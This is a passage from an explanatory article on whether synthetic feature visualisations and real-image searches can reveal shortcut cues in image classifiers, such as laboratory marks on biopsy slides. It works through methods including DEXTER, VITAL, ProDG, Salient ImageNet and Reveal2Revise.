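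A viewer who always guesses the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any network and any rule that makes predictions from the four facts, there is a network with the same four facts for which the rule is wrong by half the range or more on at least one input. According to a second theorem, no rule can even guarantee a correct answer about whether an input's score is closer to the highest or the lowest.

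A laboratory mark can illustrate the argument behind the proof. Suppose the tumour score depends only on the strength of the mark, from 0 to 1. Model A's score stays at 0 until the mark reaches strength 0.5, then rises steadily to 1. Model B's score rises steadily from 0, reaches 1 at strength 0.5 and stays there. In both models, an image without a mark has the lowest score and an image with a full-strength mark has the highest. But a slide with a mark of strength 0.5 scores 0 in model A and 1 in model B, so any single prediction of its score is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. If the marks on real slides never exceed strength 0.5, they have no effect on model A's score but do affect model B's.

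Knowing more about the network does not always help the viewer. The first theorem still holds if the viewer knows that the score only rises as the inputs rise, that it consists of straight-line pieces, or that the network fits its training distribution as well as any function could. Knowing a limit on how steeply the score can change does help, if the limit is low enough.

Even a linear model can be unreadable from its best and worst inputs. The earlier example, score = 1·shape + 3·mark, was readable because the input had a fixed total length. If each cue can instead vary separately between 0 and 1, as pixels do, the best input is (1, 1), with a score of 4, and the worst is (0, 0), with a score of 0. The model 3·shape + 1·mark has the same best and worst inputs, with the same scores. Yet an unmarked slide with the full tumour-like cell shape scores 1 in the first model and 3 in the second.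 Geirhos and colleagues note that linear models become readable again if the inputs have no bounds, and that a penalty during the search might have the same effect. The theorem therefore does not fully cover the penalties used in practice, although deep networks are far from linear.

The theorem is a worst-case result, which proves that nearly every network has a twin whose synthetic images are misleading but not that training ever produces one. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training on photographs tends to produce networks whose synthetic images are not misleading. They add that their counterexamples are very simple functions, so one cannot dismiss them as too contrived for training to reach. A viewer can still make correct predictions about a particular network, and people have beaten chance in some experiments, but the viewer cannot know beforehand which kind of network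 it is.

A developer looking for a shortcut also needs less than the theorem rules out, because they don't have to predict the score of every possible slide. If a mark appears in the synthetic tumour image and erasing it lowers the score, the model responds to marks in at least one setting, regardless of the theorem. This doesn't show whether the model also responds to marks on real slides, but the developer can test that. Geirhos and colleagues say their proof also applies to an alternative method, looking at the real images with the highest scores.

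### The reply from Tagade and Rumbelow

Tagade and Rumbelow responded to an early version of the paper in 2023. They do not dispute the theorem, but reply that a test set offers no guarantee either. This is too strong as a general claim. If a model classifies 95% of 1,000 randomly chosen slides correctly, its accuracy on further slides from the same source is very probably within about 1.4 percentage points of that figure. No comparable guarantee exists for a synthetic image. But neither method has a guarantee for slides from another hospital, so the reply is right about the cases that matter most here, where shortcuts cause harm. Their argument therefore supports using synthetic images alongside testing, but not relying on them to verify a model.

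On their conference poster, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend the images for generating hypotheses but advise against using them for confirmation. The two sides mostly agree about using them to generate hypotheses.

Their real disagreement is about path similarity. Tagade and Rumbelow accepted it as a test and designed their procedure, with its large random movements, to pass it. They took 11 classes at random, averaged the activations of 100 photographs of each class, and computed the rank correlation between each synthetic image and its class average. They then made the same comparison for individual photographs. Averaged over all layers, the unscaled correlations were:

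| Compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic class images | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

These figures have spreads of 0.05 to 0.07. On a scale where photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of other classes score 0, the synthetic images score about 1.4 in ResNet-18 and 1.6 in InceptionV1. Tagade and Rumbelow wanted the synthetic image to be at least as close to the class average as photographs are in every layer, but by rank correlation it was that close in 38 of 67 layers in ResNet-18 and 147 of 224 in InceptionV1. By the total difference in activation, it was that close in 55 of 67 and 150 of 223.

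The best evidence for the new procedure is a small comparison with a public version of Olah and colleagues' older method. For "mosquito net", "Alaskan malamute" and "flute" in ResNet-18, images from the new procedure had average correlations of 0.61, 0.53 and 0.54, while images from the older method had 0.33, 0.22 and 0.31. The older method's values are all below the 0.41 average for photographs of other classes, which agrees with the finding that the network processes the older images abnormally. The new procedure evidently avoids the most severe abnormalities, at least for the examples shown.

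### Why a synthetic image can score higher than a photograph

Surprisingly, a synthetic image can be more typical of a class than real members are. This is probably because every photograph has quirks, such as an unusual background or angle, that pull its activations away from the class average. An input with few quirks can have activations closer to that average, even if it contains few of the class's features.

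A simplified calculation shows how large the advantage could be. Suppose that a photograph's activations are the sum of three unrelated patterns: one common to all photographs, one common to its class and one peculiar to itself. Averaging 100 photographs removes nearly all of the peculiar part. The ResNet-18 figures of 0.50 and 0.41 then determine how much each pattern contributes to the variance of a photograph's activations:

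- common and class patterns together: 0.50² = 25%
- common pattern: 0.50 × 0.41 = 20.5%
- class pattern: 4.5%
- peculiar pattern: 75%

An input that produced only the common pattern, and nothing specific to the class, would have a correlation of √(0.205 / 0.25), or 0.91, with the class average. If it also had half as much peculiar variance as a photograph, the correlation would be 0.205 / (0.50 × √0.58), or 0.54, which is the same as for the synthetic images.

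A correlation of 0.54 therefore doesn't prove that an image activates the units that distinguish its class. The calculation doesn't show that the synthetic images contain nothing of their class, since the network gives them high class scores. It also treats rank correlations as ordinary ones and an average over layers as a single layer. Two details in Tagade and Rumbelow fit the same explanation. Their unscaled curves for the three kinds of image run close together through most of the network and separate only near the end, so the class makes little difference in most layers. The synthetic images also did unusually well in the early layers, where an image without much odd detail should have an advantage.

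Geirhos and colleagues compared synthetic images with individual photographs instead of an average. With ordinary correlations, this difference has little effect, because using individual photographs shrinks all the figures in about the same proportion and the rescaling cancels the change. An input without quirks therefore has the same advantage on both versions of the measure. Comparing the synthetic flute with the average malamute would be a simple way to separate typicality from class content. If the score were again 0.54, the agreement would have nothing to do with flutes. Tagade and Rumbelow report no comparison between a synthetic image and the wrong class.

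Their choice of settings raises a separate doubt. They tuned the random movements for high similarity to 100 goldfish photographs, then cited high similarity as evidence that the method works. If images with fewer quirks score higher on this measure, the tuning would tend to select settings that produce such images, and those images would also score well for new classes and in a second network. Simple overfitting is ruled out because goldfish was not among the 11 test classes and the settings did just as well in InceptionV1, which played no part in the choice, but neither check rules out this selection effect.

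*Feature Accentuation* (2024) later repeated the measurement, comparing images in pairs with ordinary correlation. Its search starts from a real photograph, raises the class score, and penalises changes to the photograph's activations in one of the network's layers. Conventional synthetic images again scored low on the similarity measure, which independently supports Geirhos and colleagues on the older methods. The altered photographs scored higher than unaltered ones, as Tagade and Rumbelow's images had. Without the penalty, this advantage disappeared and the results moved back towards those of conventional images, so starting from a real photograph was not enough to produce the higher scores.

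*Feature Accentuation* also acknowledges that an image may have to depart from the original photograph to expose a spurious feature, but that the penalty discourages such departures. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) go further in *VITAL*, where the search aims for activations that resemble those of real images instead of a high score. High path similarity would then be largely a result of the method's design.

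*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares three methods of generating synthetic images by how closely the images resemble real ones of the same class and how well they transfer to six other classifiers. An image could score well on both measures even if the original network processed it very differently from a photograph.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Correlation can show that two images activate similar units, but not that the network needs those units to classify either image. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), which is about heatmaps, separates these two questions and answers the second by intervening inside the network. Researchers could do the same here by finding the units in the middle layers that a synthetic flute activates most, switching them off, and measuring how often the network still recognises real flutes. They would then compare this with the effect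 of switching off an equal number of other units that respond just as strongly to real flutes. If switching off the first set reduced accuracy much more, the network would be using the same units for synthetic and real flutes, whatever the correlation. If it reduced accuracy no more than switching off the second set, the critics would be right that the synthetic flute misrepresents how the network classifies real ones.

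That would settle how the network processes the images. To find out whether the images expose shortcuts, researchers would need models with a *planted shortcut*, a cue deliberately trained into a model so that the right answer is known. They could train many classifiers on the same slides, varying how strongly a laboratory mark correlates with the tumour label, and include some models like the earlier one whose response to the mark levels off at low strength. People who didn't know which model was which would judge from the synthetic images how much each model relied on the mark. The researchers would measure the actual reliance by adding the mark to real slides and removing it, then check whether the judgements were more accurate for images with high path similarity. If they were not, path similarity would be the wrong test for this purpose, and both the low scores of the older images and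 the high scores of the newer ones would be weak evidence of whether those images expose shortcuts.

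## The case for adding knowledge of real images to the synthesis

Geirhos and colleagues used a method that does little to keep its synthetic images close to photographs. Some researchers accept their finding but still think it is worth looking for the input that a model scores highest for "tumour", as long as the search covers only realistic images instead of every possible arrangement of pixels.

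In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) searched over the inputs of a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. Later work such as *DiG-IN* (2023) and *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) instead used diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, usually following a written prompt.

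DiffExplainer looks for a prompt rather than an image:

t* = argmax over t of the average over z of [log probability of the class for G(t, z)]

Here G is the diffusion model, t is the prompt and z is the noise from which the picture starts. The program draws fresh noise at every step, so a prompt does well only if it works for many different pictures. The formula has no penalty for unnatural images because the diffusion model makes them realistic. Part of the prompt is a *soft* word, a list of numbers that takes the place of a word but need not match any real word.

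Realism makes the pictures more useful as evidence, as well as easier to read. When Pennisi and colleagues ran the search for "padlock" on a network trained on ImageNet, they got a pattern of wood with no padlock in it. If a picture could pass for a photograph of planks and the network classifies it as a padlock, the network has made a mistake on something close to a real photograph. For CaffeNet's "bee" class, their search produced flowers without bees, whereas the 2016 generator had produced bees. They argue that the older generator could hide such a shortcut because it can produce only the kinds of picture it was trained on. To confirm the shortcut, a developer could show CaffeNet real photographs of flowers and count how many it classifies as bees.

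They also tried to automate the verdict. For each of the five most important units behind a class, a program synthesised pictures and a second model looked for the object that the class is named after. If the object filled too little of the picture, the program classified the unit as spurious. They compared these verdicts with human labels from Salient ImageNet on 90 ImageNet classes. Agreement exceeded 80% for living things when people had labelled all five units the same way, but fell to about 50%, which is chance level, for classes with mixed labels. Pennisi and colleagues attribute this to the labels, but the search may be the cause, because it maximised the class probability along with each unit's output. That could have made the pictures for a class's five units look alike, in which case the program would give all five the same verdict, which can't be right for a mixed class. They also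 acknowledge that some searches get stuck and produce unclear images, depending on the random start.

### How DEXTER works

Soft words have the drawback that nobody can read them. In *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), the search has to use dictionary words, and a language model turns the results into a written report. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The program starts from a sentence with six blanks, of the form "a picture of a … with … and …". BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, chooses a word for each blank.
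2. A list of 768 numbers in front of the sentence influences BERT's choices. These are the only numbers that the program adjusts.
3. Stable Diffusion, a public diffusion model, draws a picture from the completed sentence.
4. The classifier gives the picture a probability for the chosen class. The program works backwards through the classifier, the diffusion model and BERT to find out how each of the 768 numbers affects that probability.
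5. The program changes the numbers in the direction that raises the probability, and BERT chooses again. This can go on for up to 5,000 rounds.
6. A commercial language model, GPT-4o mini, captions 50 pictures that the classifier assigned to the class. A second copy reads the captions and writes a report on what the classifier seems to rely on and whether it is biased.

The search has far less freedom than one over the 150,528 numbers in a small colour image. It controls the pixels only through the choice of words, so it can't add a little noise to every pixel. But choosing a word is a discrete step with no gradient to follow, so Carnemolla and colleagues used a standard smooth approximation. The signal that reached the 768 numbers was still very weak, so they also kept a record of which word had done best on average in each blank and rewarded BERT for choosing it again. With this reward,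 75% of the pictures from the finished prompts activated the intended class, compared with 12% without it.

Those percentages are *activation rates*. Stable Diffusion draws 100 pictures from the search's final words, and the activation rate is the share of them that the classifier assigns to the intended class. Carnemolla and colleagues measured it for 30 ImageNet classes. In 15 classes, people had labelled all five of the most important units as spurious, and in the other 15 they had labelled all five as core, meaning that the units respond to the object itself. The figures after ± are the spread between classes.

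| Prompt | Spurious-feature classes | Core-feature classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 43.1% ± 38.9 | 86.4% ± 23.8 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2% ± 40.8 | 78.5% ± 34.0 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.2% ± 41.1 | 47.7% ± 44.8 |
| DEXTER's words | 63.0% ± 31.2 | 87.9% ± 15.1 |

The gain over the class name is 20 points where the labels suggest shortcuts and almost nothing elsewhere, as we would expect if DEXTER finds context that the classifier depends on. But the evidence is not strong. With 15 classes and such large spreads, 20 points is only about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two sets of results as independent. Comparing the prompts class by class could give a clearer answer.

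A high activation rate also doesn't mean that the words reveal a shortcut. One search for "patio", one of the 15 spurious-feature classes, moved from "head" and "book" through "house", "courtyard" and "terrace" to "patio". Pictures of patios activate the class every time, so the search met its objective, but a developer would learn nothing about a shortcut from the word.

### What DEXTER found

The dog-sled example is more informative because Carnemolla and colleagues maximised the five most important units separately instead of the class. None of the five sets of pictures included a sled. Pictures made from the class name alone activate "dog sled" 98% of the time, so the activation rate would have given no reason for concern. DiffExplainer's pictures for the same class in CaffeNet showed dogs, snow and trees. These results are a good reason to test both networks on photographs of dogs in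 snow without a sled.

Carnemolla and colleagues also used two collections with well-known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. DEXTER's words for the waterbird class were "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor", and for landbirds "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard". Neither list includes a bird, so anyone reading them would suspect that the model relies on the background. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, few of the blond people are men. The words for "blond" were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl", which point to gender less clearly.

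The published scores for these collections measure how well a classifier performs after retraining with the help of DEXTER's words. The researchers used the words to sort the labelled training images into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and then trained a new classifier to do well on the worst group. Its accuracy on that group was 91.3% for CelebA and 90.5% for Waterbirds, compared with 47.7% and 62.6% after ordinary training. One rival method that takes its words from captions of misclassified images reached 90.4% and 90.7%. So DEXTER's words are about as good for sorting images as words taken from real errors, which is impressive for a search that used no images from the collections. But the sorting and retraining needed the whole labelled collection, and the final score depends heavily on both steps. The score doesn't show how often DEXTER would find an unfamiliar shortcut.

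The researchers tested the written reports more directly by planting a shortcut. They trained one classifier to tell faces aged 20 to 29 from faces aged 50 to 59, using a collection with too many men among the young and too many women among the old. They trained another on a balanced collection. DEXTER wrote a report on each age group for each classifier. All four reports leaned towards the right verdict, and guessing would get all four right one time in 16.

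A hundred people recruited online then rated how well the reports identified the presence or absence of bias, giving them an average of 4.0 out of 5. However, the raters had been told whether there was a bias. For example, when they rated the biased classifier's report on 20-to-29-year-olds, they read that the researchers had introduced a gender bias by including too many men. The ratings therefore show that people recognised a bias they already knew about, but not whether they could have discovered it from the reports.

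The report suggests that discovery would have been harder. It lists skin tone as the first possible bias, facial features as the second and gender as the third, and describes the excess of men as a "slight focus". A developer who didn't already know that gender was the right answer would have had three possible biases to check. Nobody had planted a bias in skin tone. It may have ranked first because the captioning model was instructed to describe the ethnicity and age of any person in a picture, while its instructions didn't mention gender.

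The search takes about ten minutes per class on high-end graphics processors, and the pictures and report take another 15 seconds. A classifier with two classes, tumour and benign, would take about 20 minutes, and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would take about a week if the searches ran one after another. These times are short for a check before deployment, and a developer could repeat the search from several random starts.

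### Matching the features of real images

Görgün and colleagues prefer to avoid generators because generators may add things to the picture. Their method, VITAL, adjusts pixels but uses real images as a guide. It takes about 50 photographs of a class and records how strongly each *channel* responds to them. A channel is a set of units that apply the same filter at different positions in the picture.

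Suppose a channel has four positions, and its responses to two photographs, sorted from weakest to strongest, are 0, 0, 1, 5 and 0, 1, 1, 7. The averages at each rank are 0, 0.5, 1 and 6. VITAL sorts the synthetic image's responses too, and changes the pixels to reduce the average squared difference from these values. An image that repeats the same shape everywhere, with responses of 6, 6, 6 and 6, has a difference of 22.8. An image that shows the shape once, with responses of 0, 0, 1 and 6, has a difference of 0.06, wherever the shape is. Matching the sorted responses removes the repetition that spoils many synthetic images, which occurs because ordinary activation maximisation gives a higher score for each extra copy.

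VITAL needs the trained model and the photographs, and takes about 40 seconds per image. Görgün and colleagues tested it on five networks trained on ImageNet. In the first of two user studies, 58 people rated the images and named what they saw in them, and VITAL's images did better than those from earlier methods on both measures. The researchers also used CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text, to identify the class each image showed. For ResNet50, a common network, CLIP was correct for 67% of VITAL's images and 69% of real photographs, but for 30% or fewer of the images from the other methods.

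The pictures are clear, but they can be poor evidence about shortcuts. In its standard form for classes, VITAL doesn't use the class score. It matches responses in the layers below, so the weights that turn those responses into scores have no effect on the picture. Take two models that compute the same features, cell shape and laboratory mark, but combine them differently:

- score = 1·shape + 3·mark
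- score = 1·shape + 0·mark

The first depends heavily on the mark and the second ignores it. Given the same tumour slides, VITAL would produce the same picture for both. If nearly all the slides had a mark, the picture would probably have one too.

One of VITAL's experiments shows how much the images depend on the reference photographs. The researchers left ResNet50 unchanged but added 20 photographs of other classes to the reference set. CLIP then recognised the intended class in 47% of the images, down from 67%. ResNet50 still classified more than 99% of them correctly, so its accuracy did not reveal the change.

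Görgün and colleagues partly remedy this by multiplying each response by an estimate of how much it contributes to the class score. With this weighting, the picture for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, showed only the cap and the colour of its spores. Without it, the picture also included the stem, which makes the mushroom easier to recognise but apparently has little effect on the classifier's score. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness to the model's reasoning. The less complete picture is more useful for finding shortcuts. The researchers use the weighting by default only for units inside the network, where it helps to remove irrelevant backgrounds.

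### Rotating the feature space

Borycki and colleagues address a different problem: networks often spread one visual feature over several channels. Suppose a dog's ear produces responses of 3 and 4 in two channels. Their method, ProDG, rotates the axes along which it measures the responses, so that the ear produces 5 on one new channel and 0 on the other. They measure success by *purity*, the strongest channel's response divided by the Euclidean length of the vector of all channels' responses at that position. In this example, the rotation raises purity from 4/5 to 1.

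ProDG alternates between improving the rotation and adjusting prompts for FLUX, the image generator, so that each new channel gets pictures of a single feature. When a user submits an image, ProDG picks the channels that contributed most to the classifier's answer and shows their pictures. The researchers tried ProDG on ImageNet and on collections of birds, dogs and cars, and asked people to match its pictures to images. On ImageNet, people chose correctly 73% of the time. The researchers did not test whether anyone could find a shortcut.

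ProDG reverses the rotation in the classifier's last layer, so the predictions stay exactly the same. This would be true of any rotation that the last layer reverses, even a random one, so the guarantee of faithfulness that Borycki and colleagues claim covers the classifier's predictions but not the pictures.

ProDG's starting prompts may also limit what it finds. It starts with the class names, gives each channel the name whose pictures suit it best, and penalises prompts that move far from that name. ImageNet has 1,000 class names to start from, including many animals, objects and materials, but a biopsy classifier has only "tumour" and "benign", and a prompt describing a laboratory mark may be far from both.

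### Readable pictures and faithful ones

A generator makes pictures readable by favouring images like those it learned from. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this mathematically. They look for the collection of synthetic images that stays as close as possible to natural ones while reaching a required average score. In the best such collection, the share of each image x is

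share of x = (natural share of x) · e^(β · score(x)) / Z

where β sets how strongly the score counts and Z makes the shares add up to 1. In practice, a generator has to stand in for the natural images.

Suppose a generator puts a laboratory mark in one slide picture out of 1,000, and the tumour score is 6 with a mark and 2 without. With β = 1, about 5% of the synthetic images have a mark, and someone who looks at ten of them will probably miss it. With β = 2, the share is 75%. No value of β will make the mark appear if the generator can't produce it. Even for rare cues, a high β is only a partial solution because it also favours strange images that happen to score highly, which the generator was meant to prevent.

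The same formula shows how a generator can add context. Suppose the classifier responds only to sleds, and the generator draws a sled in 2% of its pictures. Snow appears in 90% of the sled pictures and 10% of the rest, so about 12% of all the pictures have snow. If the search raises the share of sled pictures to 95%, the share with snow rises to 86%, although snow has no effect on the score. A viewer would reasonably suspect that the classifier uses snow as a shortcut. Because the generator learned from photographs in which sleds and snow occur together, its pictures don't separate the cause of a high score from things that merely accompany it, which synthesis was supposed to do.

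Prompts narrow the search further, since the program can only reach pictures that a prompt can produce. Zhou and colleagues argue that this misses features that are hard to put into words, and their own method uses the gradient to steer the diffusion model directly. They compared it with DiffExplainer on 100 features from inside a recent vision model, with all methods tuned to similar levels of activation. Four people who didn't know which method made which pictures rated how clearly each set showed a common theme, on a scale from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92 and DiffExplainer 1.95. Clear pictures can still be inaccurate, though, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that favouring natural images may hide unnatural features that the model relies on.

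DEXTER's dictionary words are even narrower. In a user study, people compared the generated pictures with the regions that heatmaps had highlighted in real photographs. DEXTER's pictures more often matched those regions in meaning or context, while DiffExplainer's more often matched them in shape, texture or colour. This is worrying for biopsies, because a site signature there consists largely of colour and texture. A general-purpose generator may also be unable to draw stain differences at all.

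Some of the usual quality measures also favour readable pictures over faithful ones. Carnemolla and colleagues report how closely a picture matches the phrase "good photo of a" followed by the class name, and VITAL's test with CLIP also scores pictures higher when they look like the class. DiffExplainer's picture of bare wood for "padlock" would score badly on both, even though it may be the most useful picture in this line of work.

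### Testing whether the generator is to blame

Nguyen and colleagues ran the best early test of this problem in 2016. They trained networks on 2,000 classes, half of them ordinary ImageNet classes and half made from altered copies of the same photographs. The copies had their quarters shuffled for one network, had their colours swapped for another, and were blurred for a third. The same generator produced shuffled, wrongly coloured or blurred pictures for the altered classes and normal ones for the others, so the differences must have come from the classifiers. The test shows that a generator can draw things outside its training data, at least when the change affects the whole picture. The result may not hold for a small mark in one corner.

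In the first of two checks on DEXTER, Carnemolla and colleagues started the search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The final activation rates hardly changed, at 65% for spurious-feature classes and 88% for core-feature classes. This is good evidence that the search recovers from a bad start, but it is little evidence about the generator, because both sets of searches used the same one. If Stable Diffusion can't draw a cue, or always draws snow around a sled, changing the starting word won't fix that.

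The second check added the visual cues named in each report to the prompt "a picture of a" followed by the class name. The average activation rate rose from 64.7% to 81.1%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 7 to 25 points. The rate rose in 20 of the 30 classes, fell in three, and stayed at 100% in the other seven, which had no room to improve. The clearest failure was "rifle", where adding people in dark clothing and sunglasses to the prompt lowered the rate from 85% to 68%.

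This check rules out the possibility that the language model invented most of the cues. But it can't distinguish a shortcut from a better description of the object, because the class name stayed in the prompt. Adding "women wearing miniskirts" to the prompt raised the rate for "miniskirt" from 19% to 100%, but it may just have made the skirt easier to see. Adding ice hockey players raised the rate for "hockey puck" from 0% to 79%. The classifier may recognise pucks by the players around them, or the longer prompt may have led Stable Diffusion to draw a recognisable puck for the first time. Asking for hockey players without a puck, and checking that none appeared, would distinguish the two explanations. Real photographs would be better still, since they don't depend on the generator.

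Comparing classifiers can help too, but only when their results differ. Carnemolla and colleagues examined four ImageNet classifiers and found "jeep" biased in ResNet50 but not in a version trained to resist small changes to its input. Both were tested with the same generator, so the difference probably comes from the classifiers, apart from random variation between searches. They also found "baseball player" biased in all four and suggest that the training data are responsible, but the generator could equally be the cause, because all four shared it.

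Borycki and colleagues concede that specialised fields will need their own generators. For biopsies, that means training one on slides, which gives up some of the appeal of a method that needs no data. If the slides came from the hospital that marks 95% of its tumour slides, the generator would learn to draw marks on tumours, and marks would appear in the pictures for "tumour" even if the classifier ignored them. A generator trained on slides from hospitals that never use such marks might be unable to draw the mark that the classifier relies on. A suitable collection would include marks on tumour and benign slides equally often, but the developer would already have to suspect the marks to assemble it.

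## The case for searching real images instead

A developer who has to collect slides to train a generator could look at the slides instead. Some researchers think anyone who holds the training data should do this, by finding the units that contribute most to a class score and inspecting the real images that activate those units most strongly. By definition, a shortcut predicts the label in the training data, so the full training set already contains pictures of every shortcut. The difficulty is finding them among thousands or millions of images.

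### Sorting features into core and spurious

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, used a *robust* version of ResNet-50, which means that during training a program kept altering the photographs slightly to make the network fail. The units of such networks tend to respond to things that people can recognise. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each class, a program takes the training photographs that the network assigns to the class and averages the response of each of the 2,048 units in the last layer before the class scores.
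2. It multiplies each average by the weight that connects the unit to the class score. A unit with an average response of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.0, so it ranks above a unit with a response of 6 and a weight of 0.1, which contributes 0.6. The five units with the largest contributions go forward.
3. For each of these units, people see the five photographs that activate it most, a heatmap of each one, and a copy that the program has altered to strengthen whatever the unit responds to.
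4. Five online workers judge whether the unit responds to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them choose a separate object or the background, the unit counts as spurious for that class.

An earlier method, which Singla helped develop, picked units by their association with the model's errors. It fails when a shortcut gives the right answer on every image, for example, if a laboratory marked every tumour slide and no benign one. Ranking units by their contribution avoids this problem.

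The altered copies help when a heatmap is ambiguous. In one photograph, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires in front of it. Altering the photograph to strengthen the unit's response changed the wires, which showed that the unit was responding to them and not to the cougar. The copies are made by activation maximisation, starting from a photograph instead of noise, so this approach still relies on synthesis. It also depends on the robust network, because the same search on an ordinary network often produces noise or changes too small to see.

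The workers labelled five units for each of 232 ImageNet classes and judged 160 of the 1,160 units to be spurious. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five were spurious. Singla and Feizi then checked whether a standard ResNet-50 used the same cues by adding a little noise to the region that each unit responds to. Without noise, the network recognised 95.4% of the photographs of drakes (male ducks). Its accuracy fell by at least 41.5 points when the noise covered any of the spurious regions, such as the water, but by at most 4.6 points when it covered any core region, such as the bird's head.

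Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes, which gave 5,000 class-unit pairs. People judged 630 of these pairs, across 357 classes, to be spurious. Labelling the 3,840 new pairs took 19,200 judgements at ten cents each, or about $1,900, which is cheap for a survey of such a widely used image collection. DEXTER's developers later used the labels to choose their test classes.

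ImageNet probably has many more shortcuts than the 630 pairs. Nobody looked beyond each class's fifth unit, and Singla and Feizi had found more spurious units in fourth and fifth place than higher up. Some of the labels are also debatable. One unit for "Alpine ibex" counts as spurious because three of the five workers thought it responded to the mountain behind the animal, while the other two thought it responded to the ibex.

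### Ranking the images

Wang and colleagues objected to the noise test because noisy photographs differ from those a model normally sees, and because some networks tolerate noise better than others. They used unaltered photographs instead and ranked them within each class by how strongly the spurious cues appear:

spuriosity = average over the class's spurious units of (response − class average) / class standard deviation

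Suppose a unit that responds to water has an average response of 2 over all otter photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An otter photograph with a response of 3 then scores +2 on that unit. The highest-ranked photographs show otters in the water, and the lowest-ranked show otters on land.

The researchers compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked held-out photographs of each class. All 89 networks they tested did worse on the lowest-ranked photographs, by 10 to 30 points on average. The cue accounts for only part of this difference, since an otter on land may also be in an unusual pose or further from the camera. In about 16% of the classes, networks did better on the lowest-ranked photographs. They were 54 points less accurate on "car wheel" when a lot of the car was visible, presumably because the bodywork made them answer with a type of car.

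This procedure examines the units of the robust network, which is usually not the model a developer wants to check. Wang and colleagues argue that networks trained on the same data pick up the same shortcuts. As evidence, they report that classes with a large accuracy gap in one network tended to have a large gap in others, with an average correlation of 0.69. But every network was tested on the same photographs, so if the ten lowest-ranked photographs of a class happened to be difficult, every network would show a large gap for that class, whether or not it used the cue.

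The robust network may be a particularly poor substitute for a biopsy model. Robust training makes a network ignore small changes spread across an image, and a site signature can consist of such changes. Wang and colleagues accept that their method misses patterns that only other models are sensitive to. They argue that most of these patterns are meaningless to people, but a faint trace of one scanner would also be meaningless to most people.

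Training a robust network from scratch takes a lot of data and computing, but Wang and colleagues found that they could keep the units of the ImageNet network fixed and fit only a new last layer to another image collection, which takes minutes. On Waterbirds, they found units that respond to the background. On CelebA, where the well-known shortcut for blond hair is gender, they noticed that for some units, the people in the top photographs all had similar skin colour, which contrasted with that of the people in the bottom photographs. Singla and Feizi had warned that heatmaps might not reveal cues such as race, because they have no particular location. Comparing the top and bottom photographs revealed this cue, but testing whether it causes errors would require photographs of dark-skinned people with blond hair.

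### Finding and removing shortcuts in medical models

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, work with the units of the model under examination itself. Their framework, Reveal2Revise, finds a shortcut, builds a mathematical description of it, removes it from the model and tests the model again. They applied it to four medical collections, using cues already in the data and planted shortcuts:

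| Collection | Task | Cues already in the data | Planted cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | Melanoma in images of skin | Plasters, rulers, skin markings | Black circle, as from a microscope |
| HyperKvasir | Abnormalities of the digestive tract | Insertion tubes | Timestamp |
| CheXpert | Enlarged heart in chest X-rays | Pacemakers | Extra brightness |
| PTB-XL | Heart disease in ECG recordings | None named | Static in one lead |

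To find shortcuts, a program calculates how much each part of an image, or each unit in the model, contributed to the model's answer. It then groups images whose answers came about in similar ways, and people inspect the groups that stand apart from the rest. For melanoma, comparing heatmaps of each part's contribution picked out the images with a black circle, which is always in the same place. Rulers can lie anywhere, so images with rulers formed a group only when the program compared the units' contributions. Grouping the units instead of the images picked out units that respond to rulers, white hair and a bluish tint. Someone with medical knowledge still has to decide whether a bluish tint is a shortcut or a sign of disease.

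Looking for unusual groups can miss strong shortcuts because they aren't unusual. If a hospital marked 95% of its tumour slides, the slides that stood out would be the 5% without marks. Pahde and colleagues ran into this problem with the timestamps and the ECG static, which did not clearly stand out. A related method that sorts all the images of a class into typical groups can help. Together, the methods found every cue in the table, but the researchers had planted some of these cues and already knew of the others.

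The second step starts from a few images with the cue and a few without. Each image produces a list of unit responses, and a linear classifier finds the direction that best separates the two sets. The program can then score every image in the collection by how far its responses point in that direction, so people need to check only the highest-scoring images. This method found rulers and pacemakers that earlier annotators had missed.

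One way to remove the shortcut is to subtract the part of the responses that lies along this direction. Suppose there are two units, the direction is (0.8, 0.6), and an image produces responses of (5, 0). The image's score is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. Subtracting 4 × (0.8, 0.6) leaves (1.8, −2.4), which scores 0. But the first unit's response has fallen from 5 to 1.8, and if that unit also responds to the shape of a mole, the model has lost some information about shape. Pahde and colleagues call this collateral damage. A variant limits the damage by correcting the responses only for images that appear to contain the cue.

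To test the results, they added the planted cue to images of every class, so that it no longer indicated the right answer. With the limited correction, ResNet50's accuracy on these images was 92% for the digestive tract and 76% for chest X-rays, both about five points below its accuracy on clean images. For skin it was 60%, compared with 87% on clean images, so the black circle still often caused errors, even though they knew exactly which shortcut they were trying to remove.

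### Do real images explain a unit better?

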